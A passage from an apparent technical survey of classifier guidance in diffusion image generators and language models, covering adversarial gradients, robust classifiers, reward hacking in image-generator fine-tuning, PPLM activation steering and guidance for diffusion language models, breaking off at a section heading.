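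Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, added a classifier to this process. At each step, the unguided model draws the next image from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Guidance toward a class y changes the draw to

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu + s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t),\ \Sigma\big),$$

where s is the guidance scale. The extra term comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the model's Gaussian density by the classifier's probability. Over a small enough step, the logarithm of that probability is nearly a straight line with slope g. Adding a straight line to the log-density of a Gaussian moves its mean by Σg and leaves its shape unchanged. The classifier has to work on noisy images, so Dhariwal and Nichol trained it on photographs mixed with the same noise as the generator's.

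Multiplying the gradient by a scale s has the same effect as raising the classifier's probability to the power s. A larger s therefore concentrates the output on images that the classifier labels most confidently, so the images are more typical of the class but less varied.

In Dhariwal and Nichol's first experiments, which used a guidance scale of 1 and a generator that had no information about classes, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but the images did not look like it. Raising the scale brought the probability close to 100%, and the images then did show the class. Dhariwal and Nichol don't explain why a larger scale helped. One possibility is that guidance at a small scale adds only faint patterns that the classifier responds to, like the smallest attacks that Crawford and colleagues measured, while guidance at a large scale has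 to add visible features.

The table gives their results on ImageNet. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the region of generated ones.

| Generator | Guidance scale | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without class labels | No guidance | 26.2 | 39.7 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
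| Without class labels | 1 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without class labels | 10 | 12.0 | 95.4 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| With class labels | No guidance | 10.9 | 101.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With class labels | 1 | 4.6 | 186.7 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With class labels | 10 | 9.1 | 283.9 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Guidance helped even a generator that already received the class label as an input. However, raising the guidance scale from 1 to 10 reduced this generator's variety so much that its FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) doubled, although its Inception Score kept rising.

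### A suspicion about the quality scores

Both FID and the Inception Score depend on Inception, a network trained to classify images. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, pointed out that each guided step resembles a gradient-based attack on a classifier. They asked whether guidance improves these scores simply because it is adversarial against classifiers like Inception. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so the scores could improve even if the pictures do not.

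Later work continues to compare classifier guidance with adversarial attacks. The textbook-style account in *Generative Models* (2026) calls the classifier's term in the guided step the "adversarial gradient". *NatADiff* (2025) uses guidance to make adversarial images on purpose. It finds that the attack succeeds more often as the guidance scale rises, and concludes that ordinary and adversarial guidance work by the same mechanism.

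To answer their question, Ho and Salimans removed the classifier. They trained one diffusion model both with and without class labels, by hiding the label from the network in a random share of training examples. At each generation step they computed the predicted noise twice and combined the two predictions as

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1 + w)\,\epsilon(x_t, y) - w\,\epsilon(x_t),$$

where w sets the strength. If both predictions were exact, their difference would be proportional to the gradient of a perfect classifier, by the identity from Bayes' rule given earlier. The real predictions come from an unconstrained network, so their difference is not in general the gradient of any classifier.

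On 128 × 128 pixel ImageNet images, this method lowered the FID from 7.27 to 2.43 at w = 0.3, compared with 2.97 for classifier guidance. At w = 4 it raised the Inception Score from 82 to 421, but the FID worsened to 21.5. The method runs the generator twice per step, and when both methods used the same amount of computation, its best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than classifier guidance.

The experiment shows that guidance can improve both scores without attacking a classifier. It doesn't show that the earlier improvements from classifier gradients were genuine, because two methods can reach the same score for different reasons. Strongly guided pictures also had saturated colours even without a classifier, so saturation in a guided image doesn't prove that a classifier's weakness caused it.

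### An ordinary and a robust classifier guiding the same generator

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, tested classifier gradients more directly by keeping the generator that Dhariwal and Nichol had trained with class labels and replacing only the classifier. They trained a new classifier of the same design adversarially on noisy images. For each training image, they first added the noise, then searched for a further change of length at most 0.5 that would fool the classifier. This attack used up to seven steps and stopped as soon as it succeeded, because a full attack on a very noisy image could overwhelm the classifier early in training.

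They generated 50,000 ImageNet pictures with each classifier, at the guidance scale that suited it best:

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The ordinary classifier provided 96% of the total improvement in FID. The robust classifier's recall was lower mostly because its guidance scale was higher. When both used a scale of 1, the robust classifier had better precision (0.82 against 0.80) and recall (0.56 against 0.53). On CIFAR-10 the differences were tiny, with a best FID of 7.58 for the robust classifier, 7.62 for the ordinary one and 7.67 without guidance.

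Guidance might improve FID without improving the pictures, so Kawar and colleagues also asked people to compare them. They made 200 pairs of pictures, each with one picture guided by a robust classifier and one by an ordinary classifier, using the same class and initial noise. For each pair, about 25 people said which picture was more realistic and closer to its description. Of the 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier, 32.4% favoured the ordinary one, and the rest expressed no preference. Excluding answers with no preference, a majority favoured the robust classifier's picture in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%.

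These results favour robust gradients only modestly. The ordinary classifier's pictures still won almost a third of the pairs, often because of better lighting or focus. The survey did not include unguided pictures, so it measures the advantage of a robust classifier over an ordinary one, not the value of guidance. The ordinary classifier was also unusually well suited to guidance because it was trained on noisy images. Such training is a form of smoothing, which Kaur and colleagues had already linked to recognisable gradients.

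Kawar and colleagues also reproduce a proof of Srinivas and Fleuret's result, mentioned earlier, that a classifier's gradients can change without affecting its loss or accuracy. If h_c(x) is the raw score for class c, adding the same function g(x) to the score of every class changes all the gradients ∇h_c by ∇g but leaves the probabilities as they were. However, guidance uses the gradient of log p(y|x), and g cancels there too:

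$$\log p(y \mid x) = h_y(x) + g(x) - \log \sum_c e^{h_c(x) + g(x)} = h_y(x) - \log \sum_c e^{h_c(x)}.$$

This proof therefore doesn't explain why an ordinary classifier would guide badly. The fine ripples described earlier explain it, because they slightly change the probabilities themselves. The proof does matter for steering with a probe that has several labels, because an engineer who follows the raw score of one label could be following g. Using the log-probability instead rules this out.

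### Classifiers trained only on clean images

Most available classifiers were not trained on the noisy images that a diffusion model produces at intermediate steps. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise female faces in clean photographs, then tested it on photographs with increasing noise. Its accuracy fell to chance within the first quarter of the noise schedule.

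Training-free guidance tries to use such classifiers without retraining them. At each step, it estimates the finished picture from the noisy one,

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}},$$

where αₜ and σₜ describe the mixture of image and noise at step t. The classifier scores this estimate, and the gradient passes back through both the classifier and the generator to the noisy image.

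Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, explain why the resulting gradients are still worse than those of a classifier trained on noise. Take any loss ℓ with values between 0 and C, however jagged, and average it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They prove that the slope of the averaged loss is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}.$$

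For σ = 0.5, the limit is 1.6C. A classifier trained on noisy images has to approximate this kind of average, so its gradient can't be dominated by fine ripples. A classifier trained on clean images has no such limit. The limit grows as σ shrinks, so even a noise-trained classifier has less protection in the last steps of generation, when little noise remains.

In one of their examples, they used a ResNet-50 trained on clean images to guide a generator toward a species of blue bird. In one run, the classifier's loss fell to a low level even though the generator failed to produce the bird. They also followed the gradients of several classifiers for 1,000 steps without a generator. The resulting pictures resembled the target class when the classifier was adversarially trained or noise-trained, but not when it was the ordinary ResNet-50.

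As a remedy, Shen and colleagues average the gradient over randomly shifted, resized, recoloured and partly masked copies of the estimated picture. Averaging over noise would follow their theorem more closely, but images have so many dimensions that it would take an impractical number of copies. With ten kinds of alteration, the target's colour and shape began to appear in the ResNet-50's accumulated gradient.

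Their second remedy deals with slow progress. A jagged gradient forces the generator to take more steps for the same accuracy, so they adapt the size of each guidance step:

$$x_{t-1} \leftarrow x_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\|\epsilon(x_t)\|}{\|g_t\|^2}\,g_t,$$

where gₜ is the gradient of the loss and η a constant. The length of this step is η‖ε(xₜ)‖/‖gₜ‖, so a steep gradient produces a short step.

Shen and colleagues tested both remedies together by generating ImageNet-style pictures from written prompts. One version of CLIP provided the gradient and a larger version scored the images, so fooling the first would raise the score less. The images scored 27.7, against 24.3 to 25.9 for four earlier methods. For faces that had to match a given sketch, the researchers compared their results with those of the method they had built on. The mismatch fell from 34.2 to 30.4 and the FID from 52.2 to 41.3.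 These comparisons don't separate the effects of the two remedies. The researchers conclude that adversarial gradients can't be fully eliminated without training.

They left out the random alterations when they guided a generator of human movement toward a target position and around obstacles. A simple formula computed the loss from the joint coordinates, so the gradient did not come from a trained classifier that could be fooled.

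### Averaging the gradient over time

Vaeth and colleagues measured how much a classifier's gradient changes from one noise level to the next, divided by the change in the image. This ratio was far higher for a classifier trained on clean images than for one trained on noisy images, which they call "robust" although it had no adversarial training. Scoring the estimated finished image lowered the clean-trained classifier's ratio substantially, but not to the level of the noise-trained one.

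They then replaced the gradient at each step with a running average,

$$v_t = 0.99\,v_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t,$$

which keeps directions that persist over many steps and cancels those that keep reversing. On small photographs of faces, the clean-trained classifier produced no usable images without these changes. With both the estimated picture and the running average, it reached a class FID of 13.9, which was better than the best result of the noise-trained classifier without averaging. The class FID compares the generated pictures only with real pictures of the target class.

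The effect is clearest on an artificial dataset of three kinds of sports ball on a white background. When the target was a baseball, guidance raised the share of pictures the classifier labelled as baseballs from 29.6% to 91.1%, and the class FID fell from 155.2 to 18.5. The drop in FID is the stronger evidence, because the classifier that guided the pictures also labelled them. In a test with larger photographs of faces, the guiding classifier gave more than 99% of the results the target label, but the class FID improved by only 7.5 points. Male faces changed slightly toward features the classifier associated with women.

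A stable gradient is not necessarily meaningful. *GradCheck* (2024), an earlier paper from the same research group, smoothed the gradients of a clean-trained classifier without using the estimated picture. The gradients became more stable, but the pictures barely improved. Smoothing worked only when combined with the estimated picture, with nearly 86% of pictures labelled as the target and an FID of about 24. Averaging gradients removes errors that vary between steps, but not errors the classifier repeats at every step.

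### Rewards in place of class labels

A reward model is a network trained to predict a judgement, often which of two pictures people prefer. Engineers can use its score to guide or retrain a generator. The score can then rise while the pictures get no better or even get worse, which is called reward hacking.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, treat reward hacking as an adversarial attack on the reward model, with the generator as the attacker. They studied methods that retrain a diffusion model by passing the reward's gradient back through the picture into the generator's weights. Their remedy replaces the reward r(x) with the lowest reward near the picture x:

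$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} r(x + \delta) \approx r\left(x - \rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right).$$

The method moves the picture a distance ρ against the reward's gradient, then uses the gradient at the new point. A picture on a narrow peak of the reward loses most of its score when moved this way, while one on a broad plateau keeps its score. The method also shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward before computing each update. Neither change requires retraining the reward model.

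The table shows some of their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator. A reward model called HPS supplied the gradient. PickScore and ImageReward are separate models of human preference that were not used in the training.

| Retraining method | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
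| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL, flattened reward | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

AlignProp raised HPS but lowered PickScore, which is a mild sign of reward hacking. Flattening reversed the drop in PickScore. But ReFL, another method that uses reward gradients, raised all three scores without flattening. Flattening also increased HPS, by 7 points with AlignProp. If flattening only blocked shortcuts to a high HPS, one would expect HPS to fall, so part of the benefit probably comes from more effective training.

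During one retraining run, Kim and Sim measured how steeply the reward dropped around the generated pictures. This sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. The correlations fit their account, but sharpness and the scores both changed as training went on, so the correlations don't establish that sharpness caused the scores to decline. A study with 17 people supported the method, though the researchers describe the study as too small for firm conclusions.

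Flattening would not help with a linear probe. Unlike adversarial training, it leaves the weights unchanged and only subtracts the same constant from every score, so the gradient stays the same. Flattening could change the steering direction of a nonlinear probe, whose gradient varies with the activation.

### Reward hacking with a frozen generator, and without gradients

Retraining a generator can damage its knowledge of what pictures look like. *MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by keeping the generator's weights fixed and using the reward's gradient to adjust only the random noise from which the generator makes a picture. Reward hacking still occurred. When an earlier method of this kind optimised the noise for an aesthetic score, using the prompt "generate an image of a fly", the picture scored highly but contained no fly.

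The earlier method limited how unusual the noise could become. Zhai and colleagues show that such limits are not enough, because a very small change to the noise can produce a very different picture. They instead penalise changes in the distribution of the generator's output:

$$-r(x_0, c) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_0 \mid z, c)\,\|\,p(x_0 \mid z_0, c)\big),$$

where c is the prompt, z₀ the original noise, z the adjusted noise and β the weight of the penalty. They estimate the divergence from the generator's own denoising directions, since computing it exactly is impractical.

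Pictures made with this penalty stayed closer to the generator's normal output than those made with the earlier method, scoring 0.063 against 0.281 on a distance measure that the method did not optimise. In a study, 100 participants preferred the new method's pictures in 80.3% of comparisons, even though their average aesthetic score was lower. On a larger generator, the preference fell to 55.8%.

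Some of these failures are not attacks on a classifier. One of the rewards was the darkness of the picture, and the earlier method made nearly black images that left out the white cat in the prompt. The reward measured darkness correctly, but it did not measure whether the image included the cat.

Reward hacking can also occur without the reward's gradient. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) retrained Janus-Pro, an image generator that is not a diffusion model, by reinforcement learning, which used the reward of each finished picture but not its gradient. For the reward, they tried a preference model, an object detector, a model that checks pictures against prompts, and a combination of the first two. The preference model led to oversaturated colours, and the detector to simple scenes centred on one object. Every reward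 led to pictures with structural faults such as duplicated limbs.

Hong and colleagues tested eight existing reward models on 202 pairs of pictures, each pairing a faulty picture with a fault-free one. HPS scored the fault-free picture higher in 108 pairs and the faulty one higher in 94, barely better than chance. ImageReward did best, with 133 correct choices, and the object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. A reward that did not penalise a fault could not steer the generator away from it.

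A new reward, based on a vision-language model's judgement of whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts, reduced the faults. GPT-4o's average realism rating was 0.36 for the original generator, 0.45 after training with HPS alone and 0.58 after training with HPS plus the new reward. Training with the flawed HPS reward still improved the pictures overall by this measure, so a generator can exploit a reward and improve in the same run.

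### What the generator's prior corrects

In classifier guidance, the generator's own denoising direction accompanies every push from the classifier. The two Gaussian classes from the linear case show what this accomplishes. Suppose that a generator has learned the class without the property, with mean μ₀ and covariance Σ, and that the best classifier guides it. Adding s times the classifier's log-odds to the generator's log-density gives a Gaussian with the same covariance and with mean

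$$\mu_0 + s\,\Sigma w = \mu_0 + s\,\Sigma\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \mu_0 + s\,\Delta\mu.$$

The gradient w can be almost perpendicular to the difference between the class means, Δμ, but the guided output still moves exactly along Δμ. This happens because the prior strongly limits movement in directions where the data vary little, which are the directions the classifier overweights. At guidance scale s = 1, the output matches the class with the property.

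The same algebra shows that the prior suppresses classifier errors that point off the data manifold, but not errors along directions in which real examples vary widely. An error e in the classifier's gradient moves the average output by sΣe. In the two-dimensional example, with s = 1, an error of 1 in the second coordinate moves the output by 0.01, a tenth of that coordinate's standard deviation. An error of 1 in the first coordinate moves it by 4, or two standard deviations.

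Real images are not Gaussian, but the Gaussian case helps explain the experiments. Each denoising step can remove pixel-level patterns that no photograph contains, which may be why an ordinary classifier trained on noisy images guided a diffusion model nearly as well as a robust one. The prior offers little protection against a classifier or reward that gives bright colours higher scores, because real photographs vary in colour and setting. It also can't enforce a requirement that the score leaves out, such as the presence of a fly. The protection weakens further when an engineer retrains the generator, which changes the prior, or searches for unusual noise that makes a frozen generator produce rare outputs.

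Ordinary activation steering adds a probe's gradient without a prior term, so the success of classifier guidance in images doesn't imply that a probe's gradient would steer a language model well. For a linear probe, converting the filter to a pattern, as Haufe and colleagues recommend, has the same effect as the prior because it recovers the direction of the mean difference. A nonlinear probe would need something closer to a generative model of activations, which could pull each steered activation back toward those that real text produces.

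Two findings should carry over more directly. A probe that guides several steering steps in a row soon has to score activations unlike its training data, just as a classifier trained on clean pictures has to score noisy ones, so the probe's training data should include disturbed activations. The result of Zhai and colleagues suggests limiting a push by its effect on the model's predictions, as Sadeghi and Becker do, because limiting its length doesn't control how far the output moves. Methods that guide word choice, including those for text diffusion models, can keep a prior term because the language model already assigns a probability to the text.

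## Guiding generated text with an attribute classifier

Early methods for guiding generated text used classifiers or word lists to reweight a language model's probabilities for the next word. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, a method that changed the model's activations instead. PPLM used the gradients of small attribute classifiers to steer GPT-2 medium, a 345-million-parameter model, without changing the model's weights. PPLM is old and slow, but its developers expected the gradient to produce adversarial examples and designed the method to prevent them.

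### Steering one word

At each layer, a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token. The key determines how strongly that token influences later ones, and the value is the information it passes to them. PPLM changes this stored history, called H, because earlier text affects future words only through it.

For sentiment, the classifier is a single linear layer trained on film reviews. It reads the average of the model's final vectors over the passage. PPLM then chooses each new word as follows:

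1. Run the model on the latest token and the history to get a probability for every possible next word.
2. Average the input vectors of all possible next words, weighted by their probabilities, and feed the result through the model as if it were the next word.
3. Score the passage with the classifier, and compute the gradient of the score with respect to the history.
4. Change the history by a small step along the gradient, then repeat from step 1. Sentiment control uses ten such updates.
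5. Run the model once more with the changed history to get the steered word probabilities.
6. Combine these with the unsteered probabilities, and draw the next word from the ten most likely.

Step 2 is necessary because a gradient can't pass through a random choice of word. The update in step 4 is

$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H}\log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\big\|\nabla_{\Delta H}\log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)\big\|^{k}},$$

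where a is the wanted attribute, ΔH the total change so far and α the step size. For sentiment, k is 1 and PPLM normalises each layer separately, so every update moves each layer's history by exactly α. A classifier with almost no preference therefore pushes as hard as one with a strong preference.

To control the topic, Dathathri and colleagues replaced the classifier with a list of words, such as scientific terms. The score is the logarithm of the total probability the model gives to these words. This version uses three updates per word and changes only the history of the five most recent tokens.

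### The two safeguards

Dathathri and colleagues warned that the gradient, left unchecked, would quickly produce "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples" as the text became less and less probable. Their first safeguard is a penalty on changes to the model's predictions. The updates increase

$$\log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde p\,\|\,p\big),$$

where p and p̃ are the unsteered and steered probabilities of the next word, and λ is 0.01. The penalty has no influence on the first update, because the divergence is at its minimum when ΔH is zero and its gradient there is also zero. It begins to act only once the predictions have moved.

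The other safeguard, called fusion, draws the next word from a blend of the two distributions:

$$p_{\text{final}}(x) \propto \tilde p(x)^{\,g}\; p(x)^{\,1-g}.$$

The weight g was 0.95 for sentiment, 0.9 for most topics and 0.8 for religion. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (Madotto, Ishii and colleagues, 2020), which two of PPLM's creators co-wrote, described the purpose of fusion as "avoiding adversarial generation".

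At these weights, fusion can stop an absurd word that steering has made slightly more likely, but not one that steering strongly favours. Suppose the unsteered model gives a word a probability of one in a million, and steering raises it to one half without changing the relative probabilities of the other words. After fusion, the word still has a probability of 33% with g = 0.95, 20% with g = 0.9 and 6% with g = 0.8.

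### What the gradient achieved

Dathathri and colleagues tested the gradient with and without a simpler technique, which generates ten passages, discards repetitive ones and keeps those that the attribute model scores highest. People judged whether each passage had the target attribute and rated its fluency from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the share of passages with the attribute, followed by the fluency rating:

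| Target | Unsteered | Ranking only | Gradient only | Gradient and ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven topics (word lists) | 11.1%, 3.60 | 15.8%, 3.68 | 46.9%, 3.39 | 51.7%, 3.52 |
| Positive sentiment | 3.7%, 3.41 | 28.1%, 3.59 | 41.5%, 2.74 | 74.8%, 3.33 |
| Negative sentiment | 34.8%, 3.67 | 54.8%, 3.71 | 37.8%, 2.84 | 72.6%, 3.24 |
| Clickbait | 36.3%, 3.46 | 48.9%, 3.25 | 33.3%, 2.85 | 60.7%, 2.97 |

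With word lists, the gradient more than quadrupled the share of on-topic passages and made the text slightly less fluent. It also brought in related words not on the list. One passage steered toward science mentioned philosophers before it used any listed word, which suggests that the gradient changed the subject as well as the odds of a few terms.

The trained classifiers did less well. Their gradients alone produced a clear gain only for positive sentiment, and fluency fell by 0.6 to 0.8 points for all three targets. With 45 passages per target, the small changes for negative sentiment and clickbait could easily be due to chance. Perplexity, an automatic measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text, didn't reflect the loss of fluency. It was 42.1 for unsteered sentiment passages and 41.8 for steered ones. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so low perplexity doesn't guarantee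 good writing.

Steering with the gradient worked much better when combined with choosing the passages the classifier scored highest. This selection should not have raised the human ratings so much if the steered passages had only fooled the classifier. Its scores for complete passages evidently remained informative, even where its gradient had little effect on its own.

An experiment on toxic language used no ranking. Other researchers had found strings of text that make GPT-2 produce racist output, and 63.6% of its continuations of such strings were toxic. Steering against the gradient of a toxicity classifier reduced this to 4.6%, as judged by four volunteers. Among three ordinary prompts that named ethnic or religious groups, toxicity fell for two and rose from 8% to 10% for the third. The large drop shows that the method changed the text, but the trigger strings may be fragile, and the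 experiment did not test whether a random change of the same size would also have disrupted them.

None of these comparisons removed the divergence penalty or fusion, so they don't measure what the gradient does without safeguards. The closest evidence comes from raising the step size. Steered toward science with a step of 0.01, GPT-2 wrote plausible sentences about research on potatoes. With a step of 0.05, it soon repeated the word "experiment" indefinitely, even with both safeguards in place. The score measures only the probability of listed words, and repeating one of them satisfies it perfectly, so the gradient had not fooled a classifier. The darkness reward for images failed in a similar way, because it was accurate but left out most of what people wanted.

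Madotto and colleagues applied PPLM to DialoGPT, a chat version of GPT-2, with six attributes including positive tone and sport. They scored the replies with the classifiers that supplied the gradient and with separate classifiers. The guiding classifiers detected the target attribute in 73.3% of replies, but the separate ones detected it in only 49.5%.

The gradient may not account for the whole gap. The researchers also used the guiding classifiers to pick the best of ten replies, which inflates the scores those classifiers give. The guiding sentiment classifier was also weak, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 47% on held-out reviews in five classes. Human judges still rated PPLM's replies closer to the target than unsteered ones, and their ratings of how human the replies sounded did not differ significantly between the two.

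### From activations to words

An adversarial pattern can be spread across an image as small changes to every pixel value, but text can't carry such small changes because each position holds a whole word. Suppose the classifier's guidance changes the raw score of every possible next word by at most 0.1. The odds of the most likely word then change by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22. If its probability was 0.90, it stays above 0.88, so the guidance changes the chosen word in at most about two draws out of a hundred. A model that always picks the most likely word would still choose the same one.

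An exploit can therefore raise the classifier's score during the update and vanish when the model picks a word. PPLM is vulnerable to this because step 2 uses an averaged word vector. Real text never contains a vector halfway between "good" and "bad", so the classifier may misjudge it. The goal is to estimate the average score of the possible words, but PPLM scores their average vector instead. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut gives a biased estimate.

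*Are we really tilting?* (2026) studies a related shortcut in continuous diffusion models, where guidance scores a rough estimate of the finished sample. It proves that, for Gaussian data, estimating from a limited number of samples can itself cause significant reward hacking. Some reward hacking can therefore occur even when the reward is not a complicated neural network with weaknesses to exploit. This guidance also fails to choose between separate clusters of likely outputs, and the paper recommends generating several samples and keeping the best. That failure may explain why ranking helped PPLM so much, although the proof doesn't cover language models.

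When an exploit does change a word, its effect can grow as the text continues. PPLM steers the text again at every word, and a language model that has just written "experiment" twice is more likely to write it a third time. The text then becomes repetitive or drifts off topic. *FAST* (2022), which used PPLM with another language model, also found the output repetitive and added a penalty on repeated words. In one of PPLM's own samples, a prompt about pizza, steered toward the topic of space, produced text about a restaurant with "space" for additional "space spaces".

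Madotto and colleagues provide an indirect test of whether PPLM's words carry the intended attribute. PPLM took 148.5 seconds per token in their setup, so they used its replies to train adapters, small added layers that steer DialoGPT in a single pass. The adapters were trained only on finished replies, so they couldn't pick up an exploit that existed only in the activations. The separate classifiers found the target attribute in 70.0% of the adapters' replies, compared with 49.5% of PPLM's, so PPLM's words must have carried much of the attribute. The adapters also picked up PPLM's overuse of words such as "horrible" and "wonderful", and the share of distinct words fell from 0.24 to 0.17.

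Choosing words therefore removes the smallest exploits and makes many of the others visible to a reader, but text can still be attacked, as the trigger strings for GPT-2 show.

### Guiding diffusion language models

Diffusion language models are a newer kind of language model that generates many words in parallel. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) reports that they now reach 100 billion parameters. A masked diffusion model starts from blanks and fills in some of them at each step. A uniform-state model starts from random words and revises them until they form a text.

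Early versions diffused continuous vectors instead of words, so they could use a classifier's gradient much as image generators do. *Diffusion-LM Improves Controllable Text Generation* (2022) takes several gradient steps at each stage of generation to increase

$$\lambda \log p(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) + \log p(c \mid x_{t-1}),$$

where x is the set of word vectors, c the target and λ the weight of the model's own prior. Earlier guidance methods for diffusion did not include the prior in this objective, but the paper found it "instrumental for generating fluent text". This agrees with the reasoning behind PPLM's safeguards, though it comes from a different kind of model.

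Models that work directly with words have no continuous value for a gradient to adjust. They can use the classifier to reweight the candidate words instead. Huang and Tang (2025), in *CtrlDiff*, split the text into blocks and choose the word at each position ℓ of a block from

$$p(x_\ell \mid x_t, y) \propto p(x_\ell \mid x_t)\; p\big(y \mid x_t^{(\ell \to x_\ell)}\big)^{s},$$

where x_t is the current, partly masked text, y the target attribute and s the guidance strength. The second factor is the classifier's probability of the attribute after putting candidate x_ℓ at position ℓ. Huang and Tang trained the classifier on partly masked text, so it is familiar with the inputs it has to score.

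Reweighting limits what an exploit can do, because the classifier scores only real words and each word's weight also depends on its probability under the language model. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.5 and another 0.001, while the classifier gives them scores of 0.3 and 0.9. The first word is 500 times as likely as the second without guidance, 167 times as likely at a guidance strength of s = 1, and 19 times as likely at s = 3. But at s = 10, the second word is over 100 times as likely as the first. Reweighting also can't correct a classifier that has learned a wrong association, such as one between friendliness and customer service.

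Scoring every candidate is expensive. A block of 256 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 words would require 12.8 million classifier evaluations per step. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) avoids this by representing each word as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. It then estimates the scores of all the candidates from one gradient:

$$\log p(y \mid \tilde z) \approx \log p(y \mid z) + (\tilde z - z)^\top \nabla_z \log p(y \mid z),$$

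where z is the current text and z̃ the text with one word changed. This saves nearly all the computation but brings back the gradient's weakness. Swapping a word is a large jump, and the slope at the starting point may be a poor guide to where the jump leads. For the classifier with a fine ripple described earlier, a jump that truly raises the score by about 1 could get an estimate anywhere between −9 and 11. The language model's probabilities still limit the choice, but they can't tell a real gain from a false one.

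*CANDI* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) makes the gradient directly usable again by mixing discrete and continuous diffusion. At each step, some positions hold definite words and the rest hold continuous vectors with Gaussian noise. The definite words are needed because noise alone works badly with a large vocabulary. When there is enough noise to put a wrong word ahead of the correct one at half the positions, the model has few reliable words to build on, even though the correct word still outranks 99% of the others.

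Pynadath and colleagues guide CANDI's generation by adding the gradient of an ordinary classifier to the update of the noisy vectors. This exposes CANDI to the same problem that image generators have with classifiers trained only on clean data. CANDI has some protection because the model's own prediction supplies the final word at each position, so an exploit can affect the output only by changing that prediction.

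Pynadath and colleagues tested guidance on small molecules written as strings, aiming for more rings or a higher drug-likeness score. With each method at its best settings, CANDI had a better trade-off between the target property and the number of distinct, valid molecules than a masked model guided by a classifier trained for diffusion. It was competitive with a uniform-state model guided in the same way. Both properties can be calculated from the finished molecule, so success can be measured without the guiding classifier. However, molecular strings have a small vocabulary and strict validity rules, and the experiment doesn't show whether the gradient would improve prose.

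### The cost of strong guidance

Huang and Tang measured how the quality of text changes with guidance strength. They steered their model toward positive or negative sentiment and had people rate its fluency:

| Guidance strength s | Target sentiment, by classifier | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 30.6 | 0.98 | 4.51 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 35.2 | 0.97 | 4.48 |
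| 2 | 88.6% | 43.9 | 0.90 | 4.11 |
| 3 | 90.5% | 56.7 | 0.81 | 3.89 |

Accuracy rose by 26 percentage points when the strength was raised from 0.5 to 1, with almost no loss of fluency. Raising it from 1 to 3 added only 6 more points, while perplexity rose by 61% and the text became more repetitive. Human judges found the target sentiment in 84.9% of passages at a strength of 1, so most of the gain up to that point was real. The later gains are less certain because the table's accuracy figures come from a classifier.

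Reweighting does not always work this well. Dathathri and colleagues had tried it on GPT-2, multiplying each word's probability by the sentiment classifier's score. People found the target sentiment in only 18.9% of passages, about the same as without steering. The two experiments used different language models and classifiers, so they don't show which difference mattered.

Guidance can damage text even without a classifier. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) describes recent methods that guide large diffusion language models with a signal from the model itself. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026) studies the text counterpart of Ho and Salimans's classifier-free method and reports repetition and loss of fluency when the conditioning is strong. Repetition in guided text therefore does not prove that a gradient has exploited a classifier.

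The same paper trained a controller to vary the guidance strength during generation. For sentiment, the controller learned to start with strong guidance and steadily reduce it. Dathathri and colleagues had similarly found by hand that stopping PPLM's updates after the first 20 tokens prevented much of the repetition while the text stayed on topic.

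## Nonlinear classifiers of activations

PPLM steered a 2019 model using a sentiment classifier with a single linear layer. K-Steering, by Oozeer and colleagues, instead uses a small neural network and steers newer models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B. A nonlinear classifier can give each activation its own steering direction, which would help if technical and personal answers need different changes to sound friendlier. But it can also learn more patterns that raise its score and have no other effect.

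### The classifier and the steering step

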